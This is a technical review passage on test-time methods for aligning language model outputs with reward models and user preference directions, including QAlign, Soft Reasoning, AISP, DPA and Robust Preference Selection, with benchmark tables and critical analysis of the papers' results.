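For the first set, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained a reward model specifically for mathematics. They generated 4,096 solutions per problem with each method and set β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals. On GSM8K, best-of-n selection was ahead of QAlign at first, but then its error rate rose while QAlign's kept falling. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses. On that benchmark, QAlign needed a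 large budget to match majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model.

The second set used Tülu 3 8B, an open model, with its general-purpose reward model. The table gives percentage accuracy with 1,024 responses per question. Weighted voting counts each answer in proportion to exp(score/β). The last column shows ordinary voting with a version of the model that its developers further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 271,000 preference pairs.

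| Test | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | Majority voting, DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

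QAlign scores 13.6 points higher than best-of-n selection on average, but the two methods differ in how they choose the final answer as well as in how they generate candidates. Majority voting over independent samples gains 8.8 of those points without a reward model. The table also shows best-of-n selection at a pool size where reward hacking is severe, not at its best n. QAlign has a higher average than the DPO model because of its results on MATH500 and TruthfulQA, but it scores slightly lower on the other three tests.

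### Soft Reasoning: changing the first token's embedding

A system can also search near a response by changing the model's internal state and letting the text follow. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, change only the embedding of the first token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the embedding z of the most probable first token.
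2. Add random noise to it five times, giving xᵢ = z + σεᵢ, where each entry of εᵢ is a standard normal draw.
3. Place each xᵢ at the end of the prompt and let the model continue, always with the most probable next token.
4. Score the five answers.
5. Use the scores to choose new embeddings, for at most four rounds.

All the randomness is in the embedding, so each embedding produces exactly one answer. A small change to the embedding may leave the answer unchanged, or it may alter an early word and everything after it. Answers from nearby embeddings are therefore not always similar, unlike partial rewrites of one response.

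To score the answers, the same model reads all of them and writes its own solution. Answers that agree with this solution get 1 point and the others get 0. On GSM8K, this approach identified correct answers with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 80.4% when the model judged several answers together. The method then adds the sum of the log probabilities of each answer's tokens to its score, as a measure of coherence.

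In the printed formula, this second term can outweigh agreement with the model's own solution, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a tie-breaker. For example, the log-probabilities of a 100-token answer sum to −10.5 if each token has a probability of 0.90, and to −5.1 if each has a probability of 0.95. If only the first answer agrees with the model's own solution, its total rises to −9.5, which is still lower than the second answer's −5.1. The formula would need to rescale the second term to work as described.

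The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried embedding, the model predicts a mean score μ and an uncertainty s. If f* is the best score so far, the expected improvement is

(μ − f*) · Φ((μ − f*)/s) + s · φ((μ − f*)/s)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose f* is 0.80. A fairly certain candidate with μ = 0.85 and s = 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.05. A less promising but more uncertain one, with μ = 0.60 and s = 0.50, has 0.12, so the search tries it first. The version of the formula in the paper agrees with this one when μ is below f* but gives too low a value when μ is well above it.

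Embeddings have thousands of dimensions, too many for this kind of search, so the method searches in 50 dimensions and maps each point back to the embedding space with a random matrix. This loses nothing if the score depends on at most 50 directions, but this is an assumption. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed stable across 50 runs with different random matrices.

The accompanying theorem gives no useful guarantee at the budgets used in practice. It bounds the total regret over T trials by a multiple of γ_T · √T, where γ_T measures how much the trials can reveal about the scores. For the type of statistical model used here, the standard bound on γ_T grows like (log T)⁵¹ in 50 dimensions, which is about 10²⁴ at T = 20, the most answers that four rounds of five allow. The paper also defines regret relative to the best score found so far, so a search that tried the same embedding every time would have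 zero regret.

The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions from each test, without worked examples in the prompt. The voting column gives the best accuracy across three temperatures, with five answers per question.

| Test | Single answer | Majority voting | Soft Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 14.0% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
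| SVAMP | 61.0% | 79.1% | 88.2% |
| StrategyQA | 58.5% | 64.7% | 67.2% |

Another baseline also varied only the start of the answer, giving each of five answers a different probable first token. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 73.9%, and its pool contained at least one correct answer for 85.3% of questions, compared with 91.8% for Soft Reasoning. Final accuracy rose by most of this difference, but Soft Reasoning still selected a wrong answer when a correct one was in the pool on about one question in eight.

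The search ended after one round for 65% of the GSM8K questions and after two for another 30%. At five embeddings per round, that is about seven answers per question on average, plus the solutions that the model writes to check them. The method took 23 minutes to run, similar to the 26 to 27 minutes for majority voting. Since most searches were short, much of the improvement probably comes from the first five embeddings and the checking rather than from Bayesian optimisation. Comparing the method with best-of-n selection under the same scorer would separate these effects.

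Changing more of the response made the results worse. When Zhu and colleagues optimised the embeddings of the first two tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.4% to 75.0%. With 20 tokens, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below that of a single ordinary answer.

### Importance sampling on pre-logits

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) presents AISP, a method that adds noise to the pre-logits at every token. The pre-logits are the vector from which the model's last layer computes the scores of all possible next tokens. At each position t, AISP adds a noise vector v_t to the pre-logits and picks the token with the highest resulting score. The noise has mean zero in the first round. AISP generates n responses this way, scores them, and moves the mean of the noise towards the vectors that produced high-scoring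 responses. It repeats this for κ rounds and returns the best response from any round.

The new mean at each position is a weighted average of the n noise vectors. The weight of response i is proportional to

exp[scoreᵢ / λ − ((1 − α)/σ²) · Σ u_t · v_t,ᵢ]

where u_t is the current mean, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and λ and α are settings. The second term corrects for the fact that the current round draws its noise around u_t instead of zero. This reweighting of draws from one distribution to estimate an average under another is called importance sampling.

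In the first round u_t is zero, so the weights depend only on the scores and λ. With λ = 0.5, the four notes' scores of 0.2, 1.4, −0.7 and 0.3 give weights of 7%, 82%, 1% and 9%. The next round therefore starts close to the noise that produced note B. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring note, and the method with a single round becomes best-of-n selection from noisy responses.

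Kanai and colleagues show that the weighted average estimates the mean that brings the noise distribution as close as possible to a target that favours high rewards. The estimate becomes exact as the number of samples grows. But the pre-logits of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries per token, so the noise for a 128-token response has more than half a million, and each round estimates their means from only 32 responses. Each noise vector is also tied to a position in the response, so if an early word changes, the later vectors act on a text they were not chosen for.

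In early rounds, the noise changed the most probable token at only about 10% of positions, but this share grew as the search continued.

Kanai and colleagues tested AISP on 1,000 prompts from each of two human-preference datasets, SHP and HH-RLHF. They ran 32 rounds of 32 responses and compared the result with best-of-n selection from 1,024 responses. The table gives average scores from UltraRM, the reward model that guided the search. The noise-only column shows results for adding random noise to the pre-logits without updating the noise's mean.

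| Prompts and model | Best-of-1,024, ordinary sampling | Best-of-1,024, noise only | AISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama 3 8B | −2.38 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | −1.78 | −1.94 | −1.46 |
| SHP, Gemma 3 4B | −3.43 | −3.29 | −2.39 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B | −2.62 | −2.60 | −2.45 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | −3.08 | −3.02 | −2.86 |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma 3 4B | −2.60 | −2.35 | −2.18 |

Noise alone produces a pool about as good as ordinary sampling does, so the improvement comes from using each round's scores in the next. The paper reports gains of up to about 40%, but percentages mean little because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary.

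The gains are also smaller when GPT-4 is the judge. If UltraRM's scores worked as log odds, the difference of 0.99 in the first row would mean that people prefer AISP's response about 73% of the time. In direct comparisons by GPT-4, AISP's win rate in that setting was about 55%. Across all twelve combinations of prompts, language model and reward model, it ranged from 50% to 57%. This would be expected if the search partly exploits the reward model's errors, although GPT-4 may also be applying different criteria.

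Kanai and colleagues also guided the search with a second reward model, Eurus, and state that they used UltraRM for the final evaluation. If they did so for the Eurus runs too, those runs are a further check, because different models guided the search and scored the results. With Eurus guiding the search, AISP's lead over ordinary best-of-n selection was between 0.02 and 0.67, smaller in all six cases than the corresponding lead with UltraRM guiding it.

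### Parallel and sequential generation at equal cost

The noise-only column allows a clean comparison of parallel and sequential generation because both methods use the same kind of noise and the same number of responses, and only AISP learns from earlier rounds. On SHP with Llama 3 8B, AISP scored lower than best-of-n selection in the early rounds and higher later, when both had generated the same number of responses. AISP benefits from the information gained in early rounds only if enough rounds follow.

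With a smaller budget of 128 responses per prompt, Kanai and colleagues divided the responses into 8 rounds of 16, 16 of 8, 32 of 4 or 64 of 2. AISP could outperform best-of-128 as long as each round had at least four responses. With only two, the weighted average provides very little information about which direction is better.

Weighted voting is the closest parallel counterpart to QAlign. Both aim at the same target distribution and return the most strongly supported answer, but weighted voting uses independent draws. QAlign scores 7.9 points higher on average, though much of that lead comes from IFEval, where weighted voting did unusually badly. On the other four tests, the lead is 3.3 points. QAlign also used about half as many output tokens, since each step rewrites half a response on average.

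QAlign's lead is in correct answers, while AISP's is mainly in the reward model's own scores. Together, the two comparisons suggest that sequential search can use a large budget better than independent sampling. The evidence is weaker for pools of 4 or 16, where best-of-n selection was often ahead early in the same experiments.

A chain of rewrites can also take longer than independent sampling that uses the same computation, because its steps must run in order. With enough hardware, 1,024 independent responses can run in parallel and take about as long as one. If a full response takes 5 seconds and an average rewrite takes 2.5, a chain of 1,024 steps takes about 43 minutes.

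AISP can use the hardware more fully by working on several prompts at once. In a test with 32 responses per prompt, it processed four prompts together, generating eight responses per prompt in each of four rounds. This took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-n selection, mostly because each batch had to wait for its longest prompt. Sorting the prompts by length cut the time to 7.38 seconds, 8% more than best-of-n selection. Batching helps someone generating training data from thousands of prompts, but a single user still has to wait for every round.

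Sequential search also gives scoring errors more chances to build up. If each round doubles the odds that a response is overrated, five rounds raise the share of overrated responses from 1% to 24% before the final selection. Checking the reward model only on first drafts would miss this, so developers should also have people judge responses from the last round.

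## Preferences that the training data cover poorly

The calculations so far used a single score for how good a response is, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing. But one person may want a three-line note to the neighbour, while another wants a full history of the barking. Training data usually represent some of these preferences much better than others.

### Preferences as directions

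Instead of a single score, some reward models give each response a reward vector, which is a list of separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. The user's weights for these attributes form the preference direction v. Their squares add up to 1, so with two attributes a single angle θ describes it:

v = (cos θ, sin θ)

score = v · r = cos θ × helpfulness + sin θ × verbosity

The score is the projection of the reward vector r onto the direction v. At 0°, only helpfulness counts. Positive angles favour longer responses and negative angles penalise them.

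Suppose a short note has a helpfulness of 80 and a verbosity of 30, and a long note has 68 and 60.

| Direction | Weights | Short note | Long note |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0.71, −0.71 | 35.4 | 5.7 |
| 10° | 0.98, 0.17 | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | 77.8 | 90.5 |

The short note scores higher at 10° and the long one at 45°. The two scores are equal at 21.8°, where tan θ = 12/30 and the short note's lead in helpfulness offsets its deficit in verbosity. Scores are comparable only within a row because each row uses different weights.

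Some preferences cannot be expressed as a direction, meaning a set of weights on the rewards. Suppose three notes have rewards for helpfulness and length of (90, 90), (50, 10) and (68, 50), and the user wants the third because it is of medium length. The midpoint of the other two is (70, 50), which scores higher than (68, 50) whenever helpfulness has a positive weight. At least one of those two notes always scores as high as the midpoint, so the medium note is never selected. A strict limit, such as "under 100 words", also cannot be expressed as a weight.

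### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained a language model to follow such directions. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), starts with a reward model that predicts ten attribute ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. They trained the reward model on two public datasets: HelpSteer, in which people rated 37,000 responses, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They averaged four of UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness and used HelpSteer's rating for verbosity.

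The language model then learns from its own best responses:

1. Draw a prompt and a preference direction at random.
2. Write the direction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request, and generate n responses.
3. Compute v · r for each response and keep the highest scorer.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce that response when it receives the same prompt and direction.

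The researchers ran four rounds, with five directions per prompt and 16 responses per direction. The original model, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, could not follow directions at first, so for the first round they used another model that they had trained to aim for stated attribute scores.

On 2,000 test prompts, DPA gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than the comparison models, as measured by its own reward model. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, DPA was only competitive with a DPO-trained version of Mistral. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

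The researchers spread the training directions evenly between −45° and 0°, so no training example rewarded verbosity. They chose this range because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, and they saw no need to encourage length separately. They give +45° as an endpoint of the test directions, which conflicts with the training range and may be a sign error.

### The preference coverage gap

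Mao and colleagues define the preference coverage gap as the set of preference directions more than a distance ε from every direction used in training. DPA's training range covers an eighth of the circle, or a quarter of the directions that give helpfulness a positive weight. The eight directions on which Mao and colleagues tested their method run from 10° to 45°, all outside that range. All eight lie in the gap if ε is 5°, but only the three farthest from the training range do if ε is just over 30°.

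Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that reflect dominant, average preferences, but this explanation does not fit DPA very well, because its developers chose to leave out positive verbosity weights. A direction's distance from the training range also does not measure how many users want that direction or how badly the model serves them. For example, a user who wants long answers may do well with a model trained only for helpfulness, because such training already tends to make answers longer.

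If a user in the gap does get a bad response, there are three possible causes, and they need different remedies.

| Problem | How to test for it | Can better candidates solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely writes what the user wants | Draw many responses and have the user judge them | Yes, if the reward model recognises the good ones |
| The model misreads an unusual instruction | State the same preference in ordinary words and compare the results | Yes, if some candidates come from instructions that the model understands |
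| The reward model misjudges the responses | Compare its choice with the user's choice from the same pool | Only by leaving out the responses that it misjudges |

### Responses that the model rarely writes

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each chose among four responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. The responses differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and in whether they emphasised individual autonomy or economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

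Four ordinary samples from a model included at least one response expressing traditional values 15% of the time and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these rates. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values in a single call raised them to 60% and 53%. If every prompt had the same chance of success, it would take about 23 ordinary samples to reach 60% for traditional values. The actual number is higher because the chances differ between prompts. These percentages come from a GPT-4o judge that was 80–91% accurate on responses with known values.

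The models could therefore write the missing responses but rarely did, which is poor coverage as Chen and colleagues define it. A better pool of candidates can solve this problem.

Similar candidates can also make later training less effective. Zhang and colleagues tried to train two Llama models to favour each of the four values, using preferences from the GPT-4o judge. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models beat the originals little more than half the time, even with candidates from 21 different models. With candidates written to be diverse, they won about 70–90% of the time. People can't choose a response they aren't shown, so a reward model trained on their choices may never learn to recognise it.

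Researchers disagree about how similar a model's responses to the same request are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity, which supports using varied prompts to build a pool. Neither result shows whether the response a particular user wants is missing.

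### Instructions that the model misreads

A model may misinterpret a request even when it can write what the user wants. DPA receives its directions as numbers. During training, a verbosity weight further from zero always went with a stronger preference for short answers. If the model learned to respond to the size of the number but not its sign, a weight of +0.71 would make it write briefly, even though it could write a long note when asked in words.

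Drawing more samples under the same instruction helps only if the model sometimes satisfies the preference by chance. Changing the instruction, as Mao and colleagues do, is more promising.

Instructions can also be impossible to satisfy. SteerLM, an earlier method, lets users request specific scores, such as a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that there may be no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that achieves both, in which case the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable. A direction avoids this problem because it specifies the best available trade-off, but the model still has to interpret it correctly.

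### Scores that average over people

A reward model can also fail because it represents the average of many people. Suppose 90% of raters give response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0.6, while the other 10% give A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. The average rewards are

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
B: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64

A selector that uses the average returns A to everyone whenever both are in the pool, however the candidates were made. A larger pool can even make the minority worse off. Suppose the language model writes A 20% of the time and B the rest of the time:

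| n | Chance that A is selected | Average reward for the 90% | Average reward for the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Better candidates help the minority only if they also score well with the majority. For example, a third response that the majority rates at 0.95 and the minority at 0.9 would average 0.945, and the selector would choose it over A.

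Training on comparisons instead of ratings can lose more information, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. If the majority rates B at 0.95 instead of 0.6, they only slightly prefer A, while the minority still strongly prefers B. B then has the higher average rating, 0.955 against 0.90. But 90% of people still prefer A, so a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would score A about 2.2 points (log 9) above B.

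Although the raters in this example are perfectly representative, the minority still loses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) likewise points out that having diverse or representative annotators does not ensure that the reward model accounts for their differences.

Scoring by each user's own direction can solve the problem if the attributes capture the disagreement. If the minority prefers B because it is longer, a higher weight on verbosity can select B. But if A and B have the same helpfulness and verbosity and differ in religious tone, they tie under every direction.

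### Personal preferences and best-of-16

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models judge individual preferences. It used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of about five points the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addressed these points and one that avoided them. For addressing the points, human raters gave the first kind of response an average of 4.8–4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4–1.5. The scores for general quality were closer, at 4.9–5.0 for the first kind and 4.3–4.7 for the second.

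The table gives the share of pairs in which each scorer preferred the response that met the user's criteria. The ranges cover three subject areas.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple classifiers that use only writing style | 61–65% |
| Five personalised reward models, 8 billion parameters, without user profiles | 49–68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models tested, without user information | 72–76% |
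| Gemini 3 Flash with the user's criteria | 98–99% |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the main problem is missing information. Given the user's criteria, Gemini almost always chose correctly. But Gemini also wrote the responses from those criteria, so another model might do less well. The other rows probably overstate how well reward models judge personal taste, since style and general quality both partly indicate the right answer.

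Adding information about the user did not always help. When Ma and colleagues gave general reward models up to ten of the user's past posts, accuracy fell. Using a separate model to turn the posts into likely criteria reversed the drop and often raised accuracy above its original level. Profiles raised the personalised reward models' accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter versions, but in only 5 of 15 for the 3-billion versions.

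Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to select the best of 16 responses from a small Qwen2.5 model. Another language model, given the user's criteria, graded the selected responses from 0 to 1. Selection raised the average grade from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. All six reward models improved the results in every subject area, so selecting for general quality also improved how well the responses met the user's criteria.

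Accuracy on pairs predicted these results poorly. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, 49–59%, came second in best-of-16 selection. The rank correlation was only 0.26, which for six models is indistinguishable from chance, although Ma and colleagues present their benchmark as a faithful predictor of such results. It did predict them better than two earlier benchmarks.

Even the responses with the highest grade, 0.23, did not meet most of what users wanted. The small language model may rarely have generated responses that met the criteria, or the reward models may not have selected the ones that did. Letting the grader choose from the same 16 candidates would show which explanation is right.

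### Differences between groups

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that eight leading reward models gave to different demographic groups. The differences were statistically significant in every model, but much smaller in two of the best performers. These averages do not directly show how best-of-n selection will affect a group. If a reward model takes one point off every response to a group's prompts, the order within each pool stays the same, so selection changes only if the model penalises some candidates for a prompt more than others.

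*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender significantly predicted the scores of image reward models. The candidates for one prompt can show people of different races and genders, so best-of-n selection with these models filters them by demographic group. Similarly, a text reward model that gave a dialect lower scores could filter it out of a pool that mixed dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of African American Language, notes that little public information exists about who annotates most reward datasets.

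Jiang and colleagues studied disagreement between individuals by having 25 people judge each item. Reward models agreed less with human ratings when the judges' tastes differed, even though the responses were of similar overall quality. Even a perfect reward model could show some of this drop in agreement, because when average quality is similar, chance differences among judges account for more of the variation in ratings.

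Knowing a person's group may not help much either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to predict individual people's ratings. The model did better than models that used only the text, but descriptions of the raters' demographics did not contribute to the improvement. The experiment did not involve reward models, but it is a reason to ask users what they want before inferring it from their group.

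### Scoring errors under unusual directions

DPA's reward model does not take the user's direction as input when it scores helpfulness and verbosity, so an unusual direction does not change the errors in these scores. It does change how the errors combine, because the error in the final score is v · e, where v is the user's direction and e is the list of errors.

Suppose the reward model overrates a repetitive note by 5 points for helpfulness and 10 for verbosity. At −45° the errors partly cancel, and the final score is 3.5 points too low. The score is 6.7 points too high at 10° and 10.6 points too high at 45°. A reward model that works well within DPA's training range may therefore be less reliable for users who want more detail. Mao and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the reward model is well calibrated in every direction.

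Mao and colleagues may also have misread the model's outputs. They describe using the first of its ten outputs as helpfulness and the sixth as verbosity, which is sixth in the list of attributes in their prompt. But according to Wang, Lin and colleagues, the first five outputs are HelpSteer's attributes and the other five are UltraFeedback's, none of which measures verbosity. If the outputs follow that order and the code worked as described, a higher verbosity weight would have favoured responses that were better in some other respect, not necessarily longer ones.

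## Candidates from neighbouring preference directions

Mao and colleagues' method, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), varies the user's preference weights and needs no retraining. They posted their paper in October 2025, later added a human study and a second judge, and say they have released their code and data. ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper as a poster for 2026.

### How RPS works

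The user's preference direction is the target. RPS has three phases:

1. Generate candidate directions within a maximum angle of the target, and keep the k closest.
2. Write each of these directions into the system prompt and generate one response under it.
3. Score all k responses with the target direction and return the highest scorer.

The neighbouring directions affect only what the model writes, not how the computer scores it.

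Suppose the user wants a note about the barking dog and the target is 45°, which gives helpfulness and verbosity equal weight. Each system prompt starts with "You are a helpful assistant." and continues with the instruction in the table. The weights are the cosine and sine of the angle, multiplied by 100 and rounded. The rewards are invented, and the five evenly spaced neighbours are an assumption because Mao and colleagues do not list the ones they used.

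| Direction | Instruction in the system prompt | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*97 + verbosity\*26. | 80 | 30 | 77.8 |
| 30° | Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*87 + verbosity\*50. | 74 | 52 | 89.1 |
| 45° | Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*71 + verbosity\*71. | 62 | 35 | 68.6 |
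| 60° | Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*50 + verbosity\*87. | 60 | 58 | 83.4 |
| 75° | Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*26 + verbosity\*97. | 45 | 70 | 81.3 |

The computer returns the note from the 30° prompt. RPS changes the stated preference, not the responses, so the model writes all five notes from scratch. In this example, the note written for the 45° target has the lowest score, which is the kind of failure RPS is meant to correct. If the model followed the 45° instruction well, the other four prompts could waste draws.

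Mao and colleagues call the third phase "consensus selection", but it is ordinary best-of-n selection, with no vote. A response can be selected even if it is nothing like the other four.

The first phase does not specify how the computer generates candidate directions, and the choice matters. If it generates one at every degree, the five closest to 45° run from 43° to 47°, and their prompts are almost identical. If it generates exactly five random directions within 30°, it keeps them all. The second version fits the description of the experiment better, since Mao and colleagues sampled five directions within 30°.

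For more than two attributes, Mao and colleagues suggest tilting the target direction slightly both ways along each perpendicular axis. This gives 2(d − 1) neighbours for d attributes, or 2 for two attributes and 18 for ten, and each neighbour requires its own response. Their experiments used only two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity.

### The experiment

Mao and colleagues tested RPS on three language models with 7 billion parameters each:

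- **DPA:** DPA-v1-Mistral-7B, whose developers trained it to follow directions from −45° to 0°.
- **DPO:** Zephyr-7B-Beta, whose developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.
- **SFT:** Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning, or training on example responses.

Only the first model had learned to follow numerical directions. According to the model card by Haoxiang Wang, a lead author of the DPA paper, that model began as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The SFT model is therefore the DPA model before its training on directions, so the two are useful to compare.

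The prompts came from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and its successor HelpSteer2 (518). Mao and colleagues tested each prompt with eight target directions, from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°. RPS generated one response in each of five directions within 30° of the target. The baseline generated all five of its responses at the target direction and selected among them with the same score.

Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare the two selected responses, which were shown in random order. Given the target weights for helpfulness and verbosity, the model chose the response that fitted them better or declared a tie. The researchers instructed it to reject unsafe or factually wrong content regardless of length. They later repeated the comparisons three times with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same prompt.

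The table shows RPS's average win rate against the baseline. The first number in each cell is from GPT-4o-mini and the second from Claude.

| Model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 58.7% / 53.3% | 58.8% / 57.7% | 59.7% / 54.3% |
| DPO | 52.1% / 51.0% | 52.4% / 51.8% | 53.4% / 56.2% |
| SFT | 52.0% / 51.3% | 56.0% / 52.1% | 65.4% / 58.7% |

RPS is ahead in every cell, but often only slightly. If both methods drew from the same distribution and RPS had m candidates, its best would beat the best of the other method's 5 with probability m/(m + 5). A win rate of 52.0% is therefore equivalent to increasing the pool from 5 candidates to 5.4, and 65.4% to about 9.5. This conversion assumes that the judge ranks responses as the scorer does. Random errors by the judge would pull the win rate towards 50% and understate the advantage.

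The paper's GPT-4o-mini averages partly conflict with its text and detailed results. For the SFT model on HelpSteer2, the table of averages gives 65.4%, the text gives 67.3%, and the eight detailed entries average 68.0%. Averaging the detailed entries reproduces the table's figure in only two of the nine cells and gives a figure 0.4 to 2.6 points higher in the other seven. The differences don't change which method is ahead, but the size of the average gain is uncertain by a point or two.

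### Results at 45°

The largest gains come at 45°, the direction farthest from DPA's training range. On HelpSteer2, Mao and colleagues also had people compare the responses.

| Model and prompts | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, UltraFeedback | 69.1% | 57.6% | – |
| DPA, HelpSteer | 64.3% | 52.2% | – |
| DPA, HelpSteer2 | 68.8% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 51.7% | 52.5% | – |
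| DPO, HelpSteer | 54.5% | 52.4% | – |
| DPO, HelpSteer2 | 54.5% | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| SFT, UltraFeedback | 52.4% | 50.6% | – |
| SFT, HelpSteer | 59.8% | 54.0% | – |
| SFT, HelpSteer2 | 94.3% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

A win rate has a margin of error of about 2 points with 2,000 prompts and about 4 points with 500. The DPO model's gains are mostly within these margins. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RPS came out ahead for this model in all 24 combinations of direction and dataset. This suggests a small real effect, although the 24 results are not independent because the same prompts were used for every direction.

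The 69% in the abstract is the DPA model's result on UltraFeedback with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, equivalent to using 11.2 candidates instead of 5. With Claude as the judge, the result is 57.6%, equivalent to 6.8 candidates. No humans judged this comparison.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, win rates for the DPA model rise with the angle on all three datasets. The trend is less clear with Claude as the judge. On HelpSteer, Claude's judgments give win rates between 58.2% and 58.9% from 15° to 35°, then 51.5% at 40° and 52.2% at 45°. The claim that RPS helps more as the target moves away from the training range therefore depends partly on the judge.

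The SFT model's win rate of 94.3% on HelpSteer2 is unusually high, equivalent to selecting from 83 candidates instead of 5. Claude and the human judges also strongly preferred the RPS responses, so the difference must be real. But the same model at the same angle gained almost nothing on UltraFeedback, and Mao and colleagues do not explain why. On HelpSteer2, Claude showed little preference up to 35°, where RPS won 52.4% of the time, but the RPS win rate then rose to 69.4% at 40° and 83.5% at 45°. Reading the responses behind this jump would show whether the model had trouble with the weights or whether there was a fault in generating the baseline, such as truncated responses.

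### The human study

Mao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. Three of them judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided.

At 20°, the human win rates were 50.6% for the DPA model, 52.9% for DPO and 55.6% for SFT. If the workers judged all 518 prompts, only the SFT rate differs clearly from 50%. GPT-4o-mini gave 57.8%, 53.6% and 58.9% for the same comparisons. The workers confirmed the large gains for two models at 45° but not the DPA model's gain at 20°.

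The workers' definition of verbosity also differed from the one a high verbosity score implies. Their instructions defined it as "how appropriate the length and level of detail is" and warned against answers that were too short or unnecessarily long. GPT-4o-mini received only the word and its weight. The human results are therefore better evidence that people liked the RPS responses than that they matched a 45° preference for length.

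Each comparison paid one cent. A worker who spent 30 seconds on each would earn $1.20 an hour and have little reason to read two long answers carefully. Mao and colleagues do not report how often the three workers agreed, so it is hard to tell how careful the workers were.

### The number of directions and the radius

Mao and colleagues varied the number of directions k and the maximum angle on HelpSteer2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives RPS's average win rate over eight directions.

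| Setting | DPA | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3, radius 30° | 54.3% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| k = 4, radius 30° | 56.4% | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| k = 5, radius 30° | 60.8% | 53.5% | 67.3% |
| k = 5, radius 20° | 54.8% | 48.5% | 55.7% |
| k = 5, radius 40° | 57.9% | 50.1% | 55.9% |

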